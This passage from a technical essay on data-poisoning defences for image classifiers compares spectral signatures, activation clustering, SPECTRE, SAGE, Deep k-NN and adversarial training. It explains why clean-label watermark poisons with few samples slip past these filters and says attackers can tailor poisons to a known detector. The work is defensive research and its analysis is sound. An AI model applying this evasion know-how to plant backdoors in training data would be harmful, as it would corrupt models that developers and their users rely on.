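Their explanation is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training amplifies it in the features. The same method failed on raw pixels, where nothing has amplified it. An overlay would probably be hard to find in raw pixels too. With the made-up numbers used earlier for frog pictures, 50 poisons shifted by 15 levels at each of 3,072 pixel values add about 6,800 to the class's variance in the airplane's direction. The pictures' total variance would be about 11 million. If differences in overall brightness made up only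 a tenth of that, the variance in the brightness direction would be 1.1 million, enough to hide the airplane.

#### Why 50 poisons may be too few

A similar calculation applies to the features. Let ε be the share of poisons in the class and Δ the distance between the average poison and the average clean picture. The poisons add

ε(1−ε)Δ²

to the variance in the direction that separates the two averages. With 50 poisons and 5,000 clean frogs, ε is about 0.01. The added variance then equals that of the frogs' most variable direction only if Δ is about ten times the standard deviation in that direction.

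Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups reliably if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For 50 poisons, the distance must be about 25 standard deviations, compared with about 8 for 500. They did not try to minimize the constant, and the method may work at shorter distances. Still, the watermark attack can succeed with few enough poisons to make this kind of detection difficult.

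The distance also depends on when the developer computes the features. Before retraining, the collision step has brought all the poisons close to the target airplane, so they share a direction that leads from the frogs towards it. During retraining, strengthening this direction would do little to reduce the loss, because the poisons have correct labels and the frog in each picture already predicts them.

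*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes spectral signatures as most suitable when the poisons share a feature direction that clean pictures of the same class lack. Poisons with the same overlay share a pattern in their pixels, but not necessarily in the retrained network's features.

Clean-label poisons have defeated the method before. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a clean-label backdoor with 100 poisons among 800 pictures, and even assumed that the defender knew which class to check. The filter, set to pick out 135 pictures, found no poisons for most pairs of classes and nearly half of the 100 for one pair.

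Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17 poisons on average. Finding none suggests that the poisons lay closer to the middle of the class along the chosen direction than many clean pictures did. The paper attributes the failure to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean pictures.

#### Clustering

Activation clustering splits each class in two instead of looking for a single direction in the features. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data, reduce each picture's features to ten numbers, and divide each class into the two most compact groups. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% poisons, the method separated clean pictures from poisoned ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

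The method always produces two groups, even when a class is clean, so the developer has to decide whether either is suspicious. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30, so a much smaller group is a warning sign. A more reliable check is to train a new network without one of the groups and have it classify the removed pictures. If it assigns most of them to another class, their labels were probably false.

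Both steps suit mislabelled backdoors better than watermarked frogs. When poisons are only 1% of a class, the best division into two groups may follow natural differences, such as close-ups and distant shots. Even if clustering did isolate the poisons, a newly trained network would probably classify them as frogs, which matches their labels, so the check would miss them. A developer would have a better chance of noticing the airplane by looking at the average picture of the small group, as Chen and colleagues also suggest.

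Clustering can also miss poisons with false labels if the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the features of poisoned and clean pictures do not separate well.

#### Correcting for natural variation

Defenders can also miss the direction that the poisons' features share when ordinary pictures vary more in another direction. SPECTRE, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), rescales the features to correct for this.

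Suppose pictures of frogs have just two features, with standard deviations of 20 and 1, and 1% of the pictures are poisons shifted by 12 in the second feature. The poisons raise the variance of the second feature from 1 to about 2.4, but the variance of the first is 400. Spectral signatures would therefore pick the first feature, in which the poisons are quite ordinary.

SPECTRE first estimates how the clean pictures vary, using statistical methods that a small share of bad data can't distort much. It then divides each feature by its clean standard deviation, a step called whitening. The variances become 1 and 2.4, so the second feature stands out.

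This works only if the estimate is robust. An ordinary estimate would include the poisons and give the second feature a standard deviation of about 1.55. Dividing by that would make both variances 1 and hide the poisons again. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument more generally. After ordinary whitening, all directions have the same variance, so the method is no more likely to pick out the poisons' direction than any other.

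SPECTRE scores the rescaled pictures with a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The method gives a high score to pictures that cause unusually large variance in any direction, not just the most variable one. This helps when the poisons do not all differ from the clean pictures in the same way.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on attacks that use triggers. They report that it completely removed the backdoor whenever an attack worked, including cases that earlier methods could not detect. SPECTRE seems the most promising of these methods for finding a small group of overlaid pictures, but it can work only if the retrained network represents the overlay as a feature the poisons share.

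### Starting from a few known poisons

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, gives the defender more information at the start. It begins with 22 training pictures that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. It then removes other pictures that are more similar to the poisons than to the clean examples.

The features come from a separate ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 to place pictures with the same label close together. This network never trains on the suspicious data, so the poisons can't change its features. Each remaining picture x gets the score

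Σ gⱼ exp(c · s(x, j)) / Σ exp(c · s(x, j))

Both sums run over the 22 checked pictures. The similarity s(x, j) is the cosine of the angle between the features of x and those of checked picture j. The number gⱼ is 1 if picture j is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and c controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the checked pictures, and SAGE removes x if the score is 0.5 or higher.

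For example, suppose c is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisons, 0.7 to the two clean frogs and 0.3 to the other 18 clean pictures. Its score is about 0.93, so SAGE removes it. Han and colleagues report a learned value for c of about 13 in one comparison of settings and about 3.5 in another, although the chosen settings appear to be the same. With 3.5, the picture would score about 0.4 and stay, so the value matters to anyone rebuilding the filter.

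Han and colleagues tested SAGE on feature collision in transfer learning, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. They ran 20 trials at each of three limits on pixel changes (8, 16 and 22 out of 255) and compared SAGE with Deep k-NN, EPIC and Meta-Sift. EPIC drops pictures during training if their gradients are isolated from those of other pictures. Meta-Sift, developed by Zeng and colleagues, ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked pictures. The figures below are in order of the three limits, and the numbers of pictures are averages.

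| Filter | Attack success | Poisons removed, of 500 | Clean pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 25%, 35% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0%, 0%, 0% | 490, 497, 496 | 506, 272, 335 |
| Deep k-NN | 0%, 10%, 10% | 34, 85, 115 | 187, 188, 188 |
| EPIC | 0%, 0%, 0% | 388, 454, 374 | 8,804, 8,736, 8,822 |
| Meta-Sift | 15%, 25%, 35% | 37, 42, 30 | 963, 958, 970 |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons and removed at most about 1% of the clean pictures. EPIC stopped the attack equally well but removed almost 18% of the clean pictures. Meta-Sift had no effect on the attack's success rate, but Zeng and colleagues designed it to pick out a small set of clean pictures, which doesn't require putting every poison at the bottom of the list.

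The success rates are weaker evidence than the numbers of poisons removed. At the lowest limit, the undefended attack succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials, so a fall to zero could easily be chance. The fall from 7 successes to none at the highest limit is much more convincing.

#### Why Deep k-NN found so few

Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 watermarked poisons in the test by Peri and colleagues, but between 7% and 23% in the tests by Han and colleagues. A small k can't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues set k to the number of pictures per class, which was far more than twice the number of poisons (500).

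The pixel limits are a more likely explanation. They rule out an intact 30% overlay, so these poisons differ from those in the 2018 attack. With less room for change, many of them may never have reached the target's neighbourhood. As the limit rose, Deep k-NN found more poisons and the attack succeeded more often. The number found also varied between trials, with an average of 115 and a standard deviation of 92 at the highest limit. Such variation would be expected if the collision worked for only some targets.

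Peri and colleagues, by contrast, tested only sets of poisons that had already succeeded. Han and colleagues also don't specify which network supplied the features for Deep k-NN. If that network had trained on the poisons, or differed from the attacker's, the poisons' features could have been among those of their own class from the start.

#### A puzzle in the training results

Han and colleagues also tested the filters on gradient matching, with networks trained from scratch. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, and attack success, which had been between 75% and 100%, fell to at most 5%.

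The results for Deep k-NN in the same test are harder to believe. At the lowest pixel limit, it removed about 205 pictures, only 19 of them poisons. Attack success fell from 75% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the training pictures should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, and an attack with 481 of its 500 poisons left should not weaken that much. The networks trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, such as the training routine. If so, part of SAGE's effect on gradient matching may not come from its filtering either. That would not change the number of poisons SAGE found.

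#### The price of two poisons

SAGE needs little computation. Training its feature network takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking 50,000 pictures takes 4 minutes. Most of the effort goes into finding the first two poisons.

If 500 of 50,000 pictures are poisons, an expert who checks pictures at random will find one in every 100 on average. The watermark attack uses 50 poisons, so the expert would have to check about 2,000 pictures to find two. The expert would also have to recognise them, and professional annotators missed most of the clean-label poisons they were shown. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have already found one or two poisons.

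SAGE's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed several times as many clean pictures and needed about five known poisons to find most of the remaining poisons.

SAGE might work well on watermarked poisons, since they all contain the same airplane. But 70% of each poison is a different frog, and the CIFAR-100 network may respond mainly to the frogs. Han and colleagues did not test this.

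### A blended trigger with correct labels

In Han and colleagues' study, the closest attack to an overlay is Wicked-Blended, a backdoor that blends a trigger into correctly labelled pictures. It poisoned 500 pictures, or 10% of the attacker's chosen class. Besides SAGE, SPECTRE and activation clustering, they tested two other filters, confusion training and FLARE. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled clean pictures, which make it hard for the network to fit anything except the poisons. FLARE clusters pictures by their activations in all layers.

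| Filter | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Activation clustering | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Confusion training | 56.8% | 94.1% |
| SPECTRE | 56.1% | 94.3% |
| SAGE | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| FLARE | 10.2% | 45.9% |

Activation clustering made no difference, and with SAGE the attack still succeeded 46% of the time. FLARE did much better against the attack, but the resulting network misclassified more than half of the clean pictures.

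Clustering sometimes works even when the poisons are correctly labelled. Against Narcissus, another clean-label backdoor, activation clustering lowered the success rate from 91% to 4%, while SAGE lowered it to 13%. The trigger pattern must matter too, perhaps because Narcissus's trigger is optimised to push pictures strongly towards the attacker's class and so leaves a clearer mark in the features.

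A target overlay should be harder for these filters to detect than a blended trigger of similar strength. The overlay uses 50 poisons instead of 500, and training is less likely to amplify its pattern because thousands of clean airplane images counteract it. This comparison is rough, because the 2018 overlay may be stronger than the blended trigger.

Attackers who know which detector a developer uses may adapt their poisons to evade it, so a detector that catches existing attacks may miss future ones.

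### Training that resists poisons

A developer can also leave the poisons in the dataset and change how the network trains. The simplest option is augmentation, which is already standard practice, but even combined with normalisation it only halved the success of the rebuilt watermark attack.

Adversarial training is a stronger defense, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Peri and colleagues trained networks this way with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. When they retrained those networks on convex polytope poisons, 98.6% of the attacks failed. Average accuracy on clean pictures was about 85%, compared with 94% for ordinary networks. Deep k-NN stopped all the attacks in the same test and kept accuracy at 93.9%, so adversarial training makes sense mainly for developers who also need protection against evasion attacks.

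Some of the protection may come from the attacker having made the poisons on networks with ordinary training, whose features probably differ a lot from those of an adversarially trained network. The test therefore doesn't show how much protection would remain if the attacker had also used adversarially trained networks.

Peri and colleagues did not report a result for adversarial training against watermarked poisons. Adversarial training should weaken the collision step, but it may not weaken the overlay, which can change pixel values by almost ten times the limit used in training. If the attack needs both parts, as the 2018 ablation on one airplane suggests, disabling the collision step might be enough to stop it.

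Granziol tested a more recent defence, which penalises sensitivity to small input changes, against a trigger that slightly warps the picture. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's success rate more than it lowered accuracy. The developer can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up for protection.

The same work describes a way to check a trained network for signs of a trigger by finding the pattern of pixel changes that the network's error is most sensitive to. In the poisoned networks this pattern was a visible grid, even when the warp was slight, and the grid disappeared once the penalty was strong enough to stop the attack. A watermark attack might leave a fainter trace, because it has to change the network's response to only one airplane.
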